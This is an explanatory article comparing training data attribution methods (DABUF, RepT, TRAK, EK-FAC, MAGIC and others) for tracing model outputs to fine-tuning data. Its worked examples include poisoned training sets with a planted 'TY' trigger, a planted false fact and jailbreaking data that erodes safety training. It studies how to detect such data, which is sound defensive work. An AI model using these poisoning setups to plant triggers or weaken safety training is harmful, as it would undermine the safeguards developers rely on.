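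That is close to a worst case, and 17% is still well above 4.7%. The new targets probably improve the ranking, but the improvement on unsafe conversations the developer doesn't already know about could be much smaller than the improvement in the table. Leaving the targets out of the ranking would show how large it is and require no further training.

Verified examples may also be diluted, because they are conversations too and contain many ordinary words. If the gradients from those words point in random directions, averaging several examples mostly cancels them and leaves the unsafe part. In the invented example, averaging 30 answers of 100 tokens each would raise the cosine from 0.84 to 0.99. But if the ordinary gradients share a direction, which is the more serious form of dilution, averaging doesn't help and the cosine stays at 0.16.

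### Evidence from short answers

Pan and colleagues' second task was to find training examples that made a model show gender bias. The answers in this task are short, and the model's own answers worked well enough as targets that DABUF did not need to replace them. This would be expected if dilution is the problem, because an answer of a few words has little ordinary text to obscure the biased part.

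However, the two tasks differ in their training data, the harmful behaviour and the form of the answers, as well as in length. If the biased training examples and the model's biased answers follow the same short pattern, the ranking could succeed by matching that pattern. An unsafe conversation from ToxicChat can be about almost anything, so its gradient is less likely to resemble that of any one harmful answer.

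An experiment that changed only the answer length and kept the training data, model and planted examples the same would be more convincing. A researcher could add harmless sentences to the short biased answers and see whether AUPRC fell, or compute the loss only on the dangerous words of a long answer and see whether AUPRC rose.

### Comparison with moderation classifiers

A moderation classifier such as Llama-Guard classifies each conversation separately, so it doesn't need a target that safe text could dilute. It usually checks for a fixed list of harms, such as violence or fraud. A developer can use gradient similarity to search for any behaviour they have examples of, but they have to find those examples first, either by reading the data or with a classifier.

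In the earlier comparison on the XSTest conversations, Llama-Guard and DABUF had the same recall. If the conversations DABUF found include its own targets, equal recall overstates how well DABUF did, because the developer knew about those conversations before the search began. Llama-Guard started with no examples from the dataset.

That objection applies less to the result after retraining. A developer who has verified some unsafe conversations would remove them anyway, so it is reasonable to count them among the removed examples. The attack success rate was 50% with Llama-Guard (95% confidence interval roughly 27% to 73%) and 5% with DABUF (roughly 0% to 25%), so the choice of prompts probably does not explain the gap.

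These intervals cover the uncertainty from having only 20 prompts, but not the variation between training runs, which could change several answers at once. The ToxicChat test, with 30 prompts, is not much more precise, since one changed answer moves the attack success rate by 3.3 percentage points. *DATE-LM* offers some independent support. In its "homogenous" setting, removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS improved safety more than removing the top 30 from WildGuard, another moderation classifier.

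DABUF gives higher scores to conversations whose gradients are similar to those of the targets, so it may remove the ones that change the model most. Llama-Guard could give its highest scores to conversations that are plainly unsafe but had little effect on the model.

### Removing the noise from the gradient

The later version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026), applies the diagnosis to the verified examples themselves. Unsafe target texts contain "critical tokens", which make them unsafe, and "neutral tokens", such as common words and harmless facts, which fluent writing needs. Choosing better targets therefore leaves some of the noise in place.

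The new method, Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), removes noise from the representations of the targets and the training examples before comparing them. A representation can be a gradient or a hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at a token's position in one of its layers. DRA was better than existing attribution methods at finding jailbreaking data (conversations in which a model complies with requests it should refuse) and gender bias. It also outperformed the best existing detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers.

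Cleaning the training examples is important because ordinary text can dilute their gradients as well as the answer's. In the invented example, the unsafe training example had no ordinary tokens. If it had the same mixture as the answer, and its ordinary gradients pointed at random and independently of the answer's, the cosine would fall from 0.84 to about 0.70. If the ordinary gradients instead shared a direction, the cosine would rise to 1, but an entirely ordinary conversation would score 0.99.

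Two simple methods could, in principle, remove this kind of noise. The first is to give ordinary tokens less weight in the sum. This works whether or not their gradients share a direction, but it requires a way to tell which tokens matter. The second is to estimate the common direction from a sample of ordinary conversations and subtract it from every gradient. This doesn't require judging individual words, and in the invented example with a shared direction, it would raise the cosine from 0.16 to 1. However, it would barely reduce random noise, and it could remove useful information if unsafe text also lay partly along the common direction.

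A curvature correction has a similar effect to the second approach, because it shrinks the components of gradients along directions that many training gradients share. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the ordinary direction and 1 along the unsafe one. For training gradients of length 1, an ordinary example's score would fall from 95 to 0.95, while an unsafe example's would stay at 15. Influence functions should therefore be less vulnerable than the plain dot product to the worst kind of dilution.

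The evidence for this benefit is weak so far. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them harmful. A classical influence function had an AUPRC of 0.09 on Llama-2-7B, 0.12 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.22 on Llama-3-8B. TracIn, which has no curvature correction, scored 0.12, 0.26 and 0.17, so the correction helped with only one of the three models. But an inaccurate inverse Hessian or the length of the gradients could easily hide a benefit, and LESS did much better than either method, at 0.59 to 0.73.

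### Using only the beginning of an answer

Another way to avoid dilution is to use the gradients of only the first few response tokens. He and colleagues (2024) did this to find apparently harmless training data that weakens a model's safety training. A refusal usually begins differently from a compliant answer, for example with "I can't" instead of "Sure", so the first few tokens can show whether the model will comply.

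This also limits what the target can detect. A harmless answer about cooking may begin the same way as instructions for making poison. The opening tokens are a good target for finding data that makes a model more compliant, which is what He and colleagues were looking for, but a poor one for finding the source of a particular dangerous detail in the tenth sentence.

Li and colleagues go further and use a single response token. Their method, RepT (representation gradient tracing), does not compare parameter gradients at all. It describes each example with two lists of numbers from one layer of the model:

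- the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which indicates how that state would have to change to make the response more likely

RepT joins the two lists into one and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined lists and the target's. Li and colleagues choose the layer whose hidden states are least similar to those of the layer before, measured on a small sample of data. If no single layer stands out, they use the last one.

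The table shows AUPRC for three tasks on Llama-2-7B. In the second task, 5% of 5,000 training examples had the trigger "TY" at the start of the prompt and a response with altered sentiment. In the third, 100 of 1,000 examples gave "Na", the symbol for sodium, where the correct answer was silver.

| Method | Harmful answers | Trigger | False fact about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
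| TracIn | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| LESS | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

RepT was almost perfect on all three tasks, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were similar. LESS found the most similar harmful examples but missed many others. On Llama-2-7B, its precision fell from 90% in the top ten to 43% in the top 100, although 250 harmful examples were available. The best method based on parameter gradients varied by task. LESS led on harmful answers but was well behind TracIn on the false fact.

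These tasks are easier than the one Pan and colleagues set. Harmful examples made up 5% of the data, about 20 times their share in the ToxicChat experiment. They came from a dataset that includes altered versions of the same requests, so the training data could contain close variants of a test prompt. Li and colleagues calculate AUPRC only down to a cut-off in the ranking, so their figures can't be compared directly with Pan and colleagues'.

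RepT may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with dilution, because half of its description comes from the prompt. In the trigger task, every poisoned prompt begins with the same marker and no clean prompt does, so the hidden state could separate the two groups without using the responses. Harmful requests likewise differ from the general instructions in the rest of the data. A search for similar prompts might do well on both tasks.

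The false fact about silver makes this more likely. Li and colleagues show an answer that begins "The element found at position 47" and gives the wrong symbol, "Na", only at the end. If RepT uses the last layer, changing the hidden state at the first response token can affect only the prediction of the next token, so the gradient there would contain no information about "Na". RepT's near-perfect ranking would then have to come mainly from the prompts, which are all questions about silver. The argument is weaker for earlier layers, where the gradient can also include effects on later tokens.

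RepT makes it easier for similar prompts to produce a high score because of how it combines the hidden state and the gradient. A token's parameter gradient is the product of its input activation and its output gradient, so two tokens have a large dot product only if both parts are similar. RepT instead adds the similarities of its two parts. Suppose two examples have prompts with a cosine of 0.9 and response gradients at right angles. Multiplying gives a similarity of zero, while adding gives 0.45 if both parts have the same length. The formula does not put the two parts on the same scale, so the prompt dominates even more when the hidden state is much longer than the gradient.

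Li and colleagues found that combining both parts worked better than using either alone when searching for harmful examples on all three models, so the gradient adds something. Pooling the features of every token made the results worse. This is the most direct support for the idea that the rest of the answer adds noise, since the data and the model stayed the same. But pooling changed the description of the prompt as well as the response, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from ordinary words in the answer.

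RepT is much faster than LESS when the developer has trained every parameter. On Llama-2-7B, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. With LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model, they took about the same time, 4.97 hours for RepT and 4.76 for LESS, but RepT's precision in the top 100 was 98.5%, compared with 38.0% for LESS. The precision of LESS varies a good deal between these experiments. In the timing comparison, it was 85.1% in the top 100 with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, twice its figure in the main results for the same model and kind of data.

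### Scoring individual tokens

RepT can also look inside a training example after ranking it highly. It gives each training token *j* the score

score(*j*) = *ĥ*ⱼ(*z*) · Σᵢ *ĥ*ᵢ(*q*)

where *ĥ* is the gradient with respect to the hidden state at one token, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the tokens of the target. A token scores highly if its gradient agrees with the sum for the whole target. When Li and colleagues traced the false fact about silver, the highest scores fell on "Na" in the training examples. This could help a developer correct one false word without deleting the whole document.

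Scaling is less suited to a long harmful answer, because the target is again a sum over all tokens and scaling gives each token the same weight. In the invented example, scaling would shrink the unsafe gradients from length 3 to length 1. Their sum's cosine with the unsafe direction would fall from 0.16 to 0.05 if the ordinary gradients share a direction, and from 0.84 to 0.46 if they point at random. The silver example largely avoids this problem because its answer is a single sentence. Liu and Yang's token adjustment, which helped to trace personal details, also avoids it because it rescales only the training example's tokens and leaves the target unchanged.

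A developer with a long harmful answer could instead select the dangerous passage by hand and compute the loss only on those tokens, while keeping the full text as context. The target would still be text the model wrote, so the scores would still concern the origin of that answer, which they would not if unsafe examples from elsewhere replaced it. Selecting the passage requires some judgement, but it would take only a few minutes for a single answer, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same.

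## Finding the documents that taught a known fact

Nobody knows for certain which conversations led a model to give a harmful answer, so a ranking of training examples for that answer is hard to check. A ranking for a known fact is easier to check. If a model has learned that a made-up function always returns 7, and only ten of its training documents contain that fact, it must have learned it from those ten. Fact tracing is the task of finding such documents. Experimenters who already know the right documents can score a ranking without retraining the model, so fact tracing tests detection with little compute.

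### Text search against gradients

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They took sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labelled with the facts they state, masked a name in each, and fine-tuned mT5-base, a Google language model, to fill the gap. The dataset, FTRACE-TREX, has about 1.56 million training examples. The target for each fact was a separate short sentence stating it, also with a gap. The main test used only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, because the gradients for a fact it already knew would have been close to zero throughout.

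Scoring every example took too much computation, so they ranked a shortlist for each fact. It contained all the supporting examples, 100 random examples with the same answer, 100 other random examples and BM25's top 100. Leaving out most of the wrong examples could only help the gradient methods, but BM25 still did better, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78 compared with 0.49 for a version of TracIn that used cosine similarity.

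TracIn improved to 0.62 when Akyürek and colleagues computed it with checkpoints from pretraining, before the model could answer the questions. Since TracIn is meant to measure what the fine-tuning examples taught, this suggests that part of the score came from general similarity between sentences.

BM25 benefited from words that the targets and supporting sentences shared, so Akyürek and colleagues made a second dataset in which each invented entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". There, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that paraphrasing the targets in FTRACE-TREX greatly reduced BM25's precision and recall. But TracIn had a similar weakness, because it missed supporting examples that posed the question differently.

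### Repeated facts and look-alike documents

These datasets differ in several ways at once, so they don't show what makes a method fail. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to change one property at a time. In its main task, each fact links an invented function to an invented constant, such as f7 always returning v7. The researchers added both names to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B as new tokens before fine-tuning it.

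Another language model wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and include tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The target is the single token v7 after the words "The output of f7(67) is". No document about f7 uses that phrasing or that input.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. They also tried adding one distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line that uses exactly the target's phrasing and gives the correct answer, v7, but as the output of a different function, g7, so it does not support the fact.

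One of the methods they tested was TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. TRAK treats the model as linear around its final parameters. For each example, it takes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. A random projection shortens this gradient to a list of numbers φ. The score is

TRAK(*z*, *q*) = (1 − *p*) φ(*q*) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(*z*)

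Here *p* belongs to the training example *z*, and Φ is a matrix with one row φ for each training example. The inverse matrix corrects for curvature.

The table shows Recall@N for 50 facts. Recall@N is the share of a fact's N documents that appear in the top N. A random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 | 50 | 1, with distractors | 10, with distractors | 50, with distractors |
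|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Repetition hurt TRAK's performance badly and EK-FAC's somewhat less, while distractors ruined both. The plain dot product never did much better than chance. BM25 still performed well because the token f7 appears in the target and in every document about f7, but nowhere else. A developer who wants to know why a model complies with dangerous requests has no such unique word to search for.

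This result understates how well TRAK can work. With a wider projection, its recall fell only to 0.51, so compressing the gradients caused much of the larger drop. Yu and colleagues also used a single model, whereas Park and colleagues average TRAK over several, each trained on a random subset of the data, partly to cope with duplicated examples.

### Why repetition hurts

Akyürek and colleagues suggested that when many examples teach the same fact, the influence spreads over all of them and the signal from each is weak. The TRAK formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the target and the N documents about a fact all have the same φ, of length 1. Along that direction, ΦᵀΦ equals N, so each document's score is proportional to 1/N and falls from 1 with one document to 0.02 with 50. Noise in other directions does not shrink in the same way. An unrelated document with a score of 0.05 from noise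 would rank below a single supporting document but above all 50 if there were 50.

The lower score is reasonable in itself, because leave-one-out influence is also small when documents repeat each other. But fact tracing requires every one of these documents to rank above all the unrelated ones, and noise can easily obscure a small true influence.

Yu and colleagues argue instead that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and that averaging over the whole document dilutes their signal. Unlike the dilution in long harmful answers, this happens only in the training documents, because the target is a single token. Dilution alone cannot explain the effect of repetition, because the documents were about the same length at every level of repetition (239 tokens on average with 50 documents per fact and 267 with one). More likely, averaging leaves the signal so weak that repetition can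 push it below the noise.

Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had 50. Some of the fall in recall could therefore come from the smaller number of passes over each document rather than from the repetition of facts across documents.

### Correcting the loss

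Yu and colleagues made two changes to the scores, and the more important one concerns the loss. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −log *p* for each token. Writing ∇*p* for the gradient of *p*, its gradient is

−(1/*p*) ∇*p*

The negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), has the gradient

−(1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*)) ∇*p* = −∇*p* / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Dividing the first by the second leaves 1 − *p*, so

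cross-entropy gradient = (1 − *p*) × negative log-odds gradient

The gradients of cross-entropy and the negative log-odds point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is smaller by a factor of 1 − *p*. Cross-entropy therefore gives a token with *p* = 0.99 one-fiftieth as much weight as one with *p* = 0.5, which is why a document that taught the model a fact can score close to zero. Using the negative log-odds removes this factor, as does Liu and Yang's adjustment, which scales every token's gradient to length 1.

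The other change is to score each token of a training document separately and average only the ten highest scores. The table shows how the two changes affected the dot product for one model, with distractors and 50 documents per fact. The 5,000 candidates include 50 correct ones, so chance level is 0.01.

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

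Top-ten scoring and the log-odds each helped alone, and together they gave a perfect ranking. Averaged over all levels of repetition, each was less effective alone, with recall of 0.14 for top-ten scoring and 0.05 for the log-odds, but together they still reached 0.99. Without distractors, the log-odds alone raised average recall from 0.07 to 0.99. With both changes, EK-FAC also reached recall of at least 0.98 at every level of repetition, with or without distractors.

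Top-ten scoring matters more with distractors because they are short, at about 12 tokens compared with about 240 for a real document. Suppose ten tokens in the document and one in the distractor each score 5, and the rest score zero. Averaged over all tokens, the document scores 0.21 and the distractor 0.42. Averaged over only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the document scores 5 and the distractor 0.5. Summing the scores over all tokens would also put the document first, and in the experiment this raised the dot product's recall with log-odds from 0.05 to 0.85. Much of the benefit of top-ten scoring therefore came from removing a bias towards short documents.

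The factor 1 − *p* also explains why distractors drove TRAK's recall to zero. TRAK starts from the log-odds but multiplies each score by the average of 1 − *p* over the document. The model predicted the distractors less well, so their factor was about 0.17 to 0.20, compared with 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents. This difference put a distractor first for every target. Without the factor, TRAK's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.85 with one document per fact, but stayed at zero with 50 documents per fact.

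The corrected score is better understood as a guess at what the document taught the model earlier, when *p* was still low. It no longer estimates the effect of one more training step, because the model trains on cross-entropy and a step on a token it already predicts would barely change it. The correction also restores weight to tokens that the model could always predict, which taught it nothing. When Yu and colleagues moved on to FTRACE-TREX, they left out the markers that surround every answer, because the model predicts them almost perfectly.

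The perfect recall may also come from simply matching the answer token rather than tracing the fact. With the log-odds, the answer token was 5 to 11 times more common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens than in the document as a whole. Each constant appears only in the documents about its own function and in their distractors. A document usually repeats the constant several times and a distractor contains it once, so counting how often v7 appears might identify the right documents nearly as well.

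That shortcut is useless on a second task in the benchmark, where the same two answers appear throughout the data. The documents teach rules for sending objects to one of two queues. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch, and any other suitcase goes to Cedar. On this task, the two changes raised the dot product's average recall from 0.04 to only 0.31 and EK-FAC's from 0.19 to 0.55. BM25 scored 1.00 again because each rule has its own vocabulary.

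Even this task is very different from tracing a long answer, because every target is a single token and the model learned only invented facts during fine-tuning. It also lost much of its earlier knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam, one model's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after fine-tuning on the functions, and to 19.7% with distractors. There is also no obvious way to choose the number of top tokens without an answer key, and the best number was larger for the rules than for the functions.

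### Removing the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues tested the log-odds on real facts by retraining. They fine-tuned mT5-small (300 million parameters) on FTRACE-TREX and chose 50 facts that it had learned, which had 11,522 supporting examples in total. For each method, they removed the same number of top-ranked examples, less than 1% of the data, and fine-tuned the original model again. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the 50 facts, compared with retraining on all the data.

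| Examples removed | Average share of supporting examples removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| Dot product, original | 8% | 7 |
| Dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All supporting examples | 100% | 9 |

The log-odds helped all three methods, and most of these figures are averages over eight training runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Top-ten scoring made little difference here, perhaps because the examples are single sentences with less irrelevant text to discard.

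The last row shows a problem with using fact tracing as a test. Removing every sentence that states one of the facts lowered the score by only 9 points, while removing the sentences EK-FAC selected lowered it by 44 and left most of the fact-stating sentences in place. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern with TRAK and BM25. A method can therefore fail to find the annotated sentences and still find the ones the model depends on.

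Some of those other examples probably taught the model what kind of answer a question needs. The log-odds rankings also reduced accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 8 to 15 points, but hardly affected accuracy on unrelated facts. mT5's pretraining data also included Wikipedia, so the model may have needed only a few examples of how to answer. Neither explanation applies to the invented functions, where only the documents about f7 could have taught the model f7's value.

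### How gradient methods compare with simpler ones

*DATE-LM* compares gradient methods with simpler ones on a wider range of tasks. Its fact-tracing task removes BM25's usual advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the documents share fewer words with the target. The table shows the share of supporting documents in the top 50 for three models. Hidden-state similarity compares the model's internal representations of two texts and needs no gradients.

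| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Dot product | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Cosine | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Most gradient methods beat BM25, the reverse of the result on FTRACE-TREX. But on the largest model the plain dot product did worse than BM25, and the cosine only matched hidden-state similarity, so this task gives only weak support for using gradients over hidden states. Hidden-state similarity did very badly on the invented functions, however, with an average recall of 0.10 even without distractors.

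Simple methods also did well at choosing training data. When *DATE-LM* used LESS to select instruction data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the model scored slightly lower on all three target exams than it did with random selection, and the process took about 11 times as much computation. A weighted form of hidden-state similarity beat random selection on two of the exams and matched it on the third. LESS's shortfall is small enough to be noise on two exams, but the results show that the gains Xia and colleagues reported for LESS do not carry over to every model and dataset.

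The third task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data also includes safe replies to unsafe requests, such as refusals. Like the distractors in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, these replies look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite. The table shows the average AUPRC. The first two rows show moderation classifiers, and the rest show methods that use gradients or hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B.

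| Method | Ordinary data only | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Cosine | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The look-alikes barely affected these two classifiers, but they greatly reduced the scores of every method that compares examples with a target. OpenAI's moderation tool, another classifier, scored only 0.27 even on the easier version. The harder version is closer to what most developers face, because they deliberately train chat models on refusals. A developer who deleted the conversations that LESS ranked highest would risk removing many of the examples that teach the model to refuse.

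## How closely the scores match the effect of retraining

Fact tracing tests whether a method can find documents that have already been labelled. A developer who plans to delete conversations also needs to know whether the scores predict the effect of retraining without them. Researchers have doubted this for years. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) cites *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and later work as evidence that estimates for deep networks usually correlate only moderately with the true effect. Some recent work makes a narrower claim for its scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, treats influence as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a prediction of retraining without it.

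Anyone who does read a gradient score as a prediction about retraining relies on three premises:

- The formula describes the optimiser that trained the model.
- A first-order (straight-line) approximation stays accurate over all the training that came after the example.
- A change in the loss on the target goes with a change in what the model does.

### Following one example to the end of training

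TracIn ignores what later steps do to an example's effect. Trajectory-based attribution follows that effect through the rest of the run. Suppose plain gradient descent uses example *z* at step 0 and then takes *m* more steps. Without *z*, the parameters after step 0 would have differed by

δ = η₀ g₀(*z*)

At the next step, this shift changes the gradient of the batch by about *H*₁δ, where *H*₁ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The step subtracts η₁ times the gradient, so the shift becomes (*I* − η₁*H*₁)δ. Repeating this for every later step, and taking the dot product with the target's gradient at the end of training, gives

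score(*z*, *q*) = η₀ g_end(*q*) · (*I* − ηₘ*H*ₘ) … (*I* − η₂*H*₂)(*I* − η₁*H*₁) g₀(*z*)

If every Hessian is zero, each bracket becomes *I* and the score is η₀ g_end(*q*) · g₀(*z*), the gradient dot product. This differs from one term of TracIn only in using the target's gradient from the end of training. Gradient similarity therefore leaves out any change that later training makes to the shift.

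In the two-parameter example, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the first part of the shift by 0.6 and the second by 0.95. The scores in the table have not yet been multiplied by the learning rate.

| Later steps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −1.16 |

B helps more than A at first, helps less after one step and is harmful after three. If a very long run used each example at every step, adding up all these effects and multiplying by the learning rate would give 0.75 for A and −2.5 for B, which are exactly the influence function's scores. The plain dot product measures an example's effect just after training has used it, while the influence function measures the effect once it has had unlimited time to settle.

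*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), tests such scores against trajectory-specific leave-one-out. This means repeating a training run with the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, but leaving one example out of the update at one step. The score should match the resulting rise in the target's loss at the end of training. This rise is easier to predict than the result of ordinary retraining, because nothing random changes between the two runs and the rest of the batch stays in place.

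### Matching the formula to the optimiser

The formula above assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Leaving an example out of an AdamW step changes the parameters and the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and the changed averages affect later steps. AdamW also divides by the square root of the squared-gradient average, so the change in the parameters is not proportional to the change in the gradient.

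Deng and colleagues therefore derive a new score, AdamW-influence. To compute it, they remove the example from the batch gradient and follow the effect on the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages to the end of training. This takes about three times as much memory and computation per step as the version for plain gradient descent. The table compares the two scores on models trained with AdamW. Each figure is the Spearman correlation between a score and the true effects of 50 randomly chosen examples, averaged over many targets.

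| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent assumed | AdamW modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
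| | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Modelling AdamW raised the correlation by at least 70% in every row. The gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser used in training. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the formula for plain gradient descent reached a correlation of 0.71, while AdamW-influence reached only 0.05.

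Both scores in the table include the curvature of every later step, so neither column shows plain gradient similarity. A score that leaves out both the curvature and the optimiser would probably do worse still. LESS is somewhere in between, because its Adam adjustment accounts for the step that uses the example but nothing after it.

### Learning rate and the length of later training

Even with the right optimiser, the correlation for GPT-2 ranged from 0.33 to 0.84. A higher learning rate lowered it every time, and so did the larger dataset, which raised the number of training steps from 48 to 96.

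Both patterns follow from the straight-line approximation. At each later step, the formula assumes that the gradient changes in proportion to the shift δ. Deng and colleagues work out the size of what this leaves out. For parameter *i*, the error that one step adds is roughly proportional to

η (‖δ‖² / √*v*ᵢ + [*H*δ]ᵢ² / *v*ᵢ)

where *v*ᵢ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. The shift appears squared in both terms, and it is itself roughly proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the effect that the score is meant to estimate but multiplies the error from each step by about eight. These errors then add up over the remaining steps.

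In the digit classifier, the correlation depended on the learning rate over a wider range. With AdamW, it rose from 0.04 at a learning rate of 0.01 to 0.21 at 0.001, 0.29 at 0.0001, 0.79 at 0.00001 and 0.95 at 0.000001. For examples used in the last few steps, the ranking within each batch was close to perfect at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues examined. An unsafe conversation used early in training would therefore get a less reliable score than the same conversation used near the end.

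However, the best of these figures come from runs that hardly trained the model. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so in 78 steps at 0.000001 no parameter of the digit classifier could move much more than 0.0001. The Llama results have a similar weakness, because training stopped after 64 steps, before the learning rate had finished its 100-step rise to the values in the table. Fine-tuning that turns a cautious model into a compliant one probably changes the parameters much more than these runs did.

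Deng and colleagues also use the error formula to estimate, without retraining, which examples have the least reliable scores. On two digit classifiers, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the ranking by actual error in the parameter changes. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a language model, but even a rough version would help a developer identify which of the top-ranked conversations to doubt.

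### What an exact derivative can achieve

MAGIC uses the same straight-line idea but calculates the slope exactly:

1. Train the model with every random choice fixed, and save enough of the run to reconstruct each step.
2. Take the gradient of the target's loss at the final parameters.
3. Go back one step, and calculate how extra weight on each example in that batch would have changed the target's loss.
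4. Convert the gradient into one for the parameters and optimiser averages as they were before that step.
5. Repeat the last two steps back to the start, and add up each example's contributions.

MAGIC scores the whole training set for one target in one backward pass. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing random 1% subsets of the data and retraining with the same random choices. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model that they fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the losses, while EK-FAC's and TRAK's predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

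The lower correlations can't be explained simply by training being too chaotic for a linear approximation, because then MAGIC would fail too. AdamW-influence approximates every Hessian from the gradients of individual examples, and in the language model tests it used only a few hundred gradient entries at a time. Deng and colleagues attribute most of its remaining error to the first-order expansion, but the error they measure also includes the effect of these poor Hessian approximations. MAGIC's results suggest that the approximations may account for a good part of it.

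MAGIC's task is easier in one respect, because it applies only to "smooth" training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were enough to make the later training smooth, but the method can't then attribute anything to the data from those steps. Accuracy also declines as more data is removed. The LDS was near 1 when they removed 1% of the data and lower when they removed 20%.

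The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which for each target is three to five times that of training the model. For one target, this can be less than EK-FAC or TRAK needs, but separate rankings for the 28 unsafe answers in Pan and colleagues' first experiment would take as much computation as 84 to 140 training runs. If the developer only wants to know which conversations made those answers more likely as a group, one pass on their summed loss is enough. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) build on this by running a limited number of passes on chosen mixtures of the targets and reconstructing approximate scores for each target. They have tested the method on a language model with 92 million parameters.

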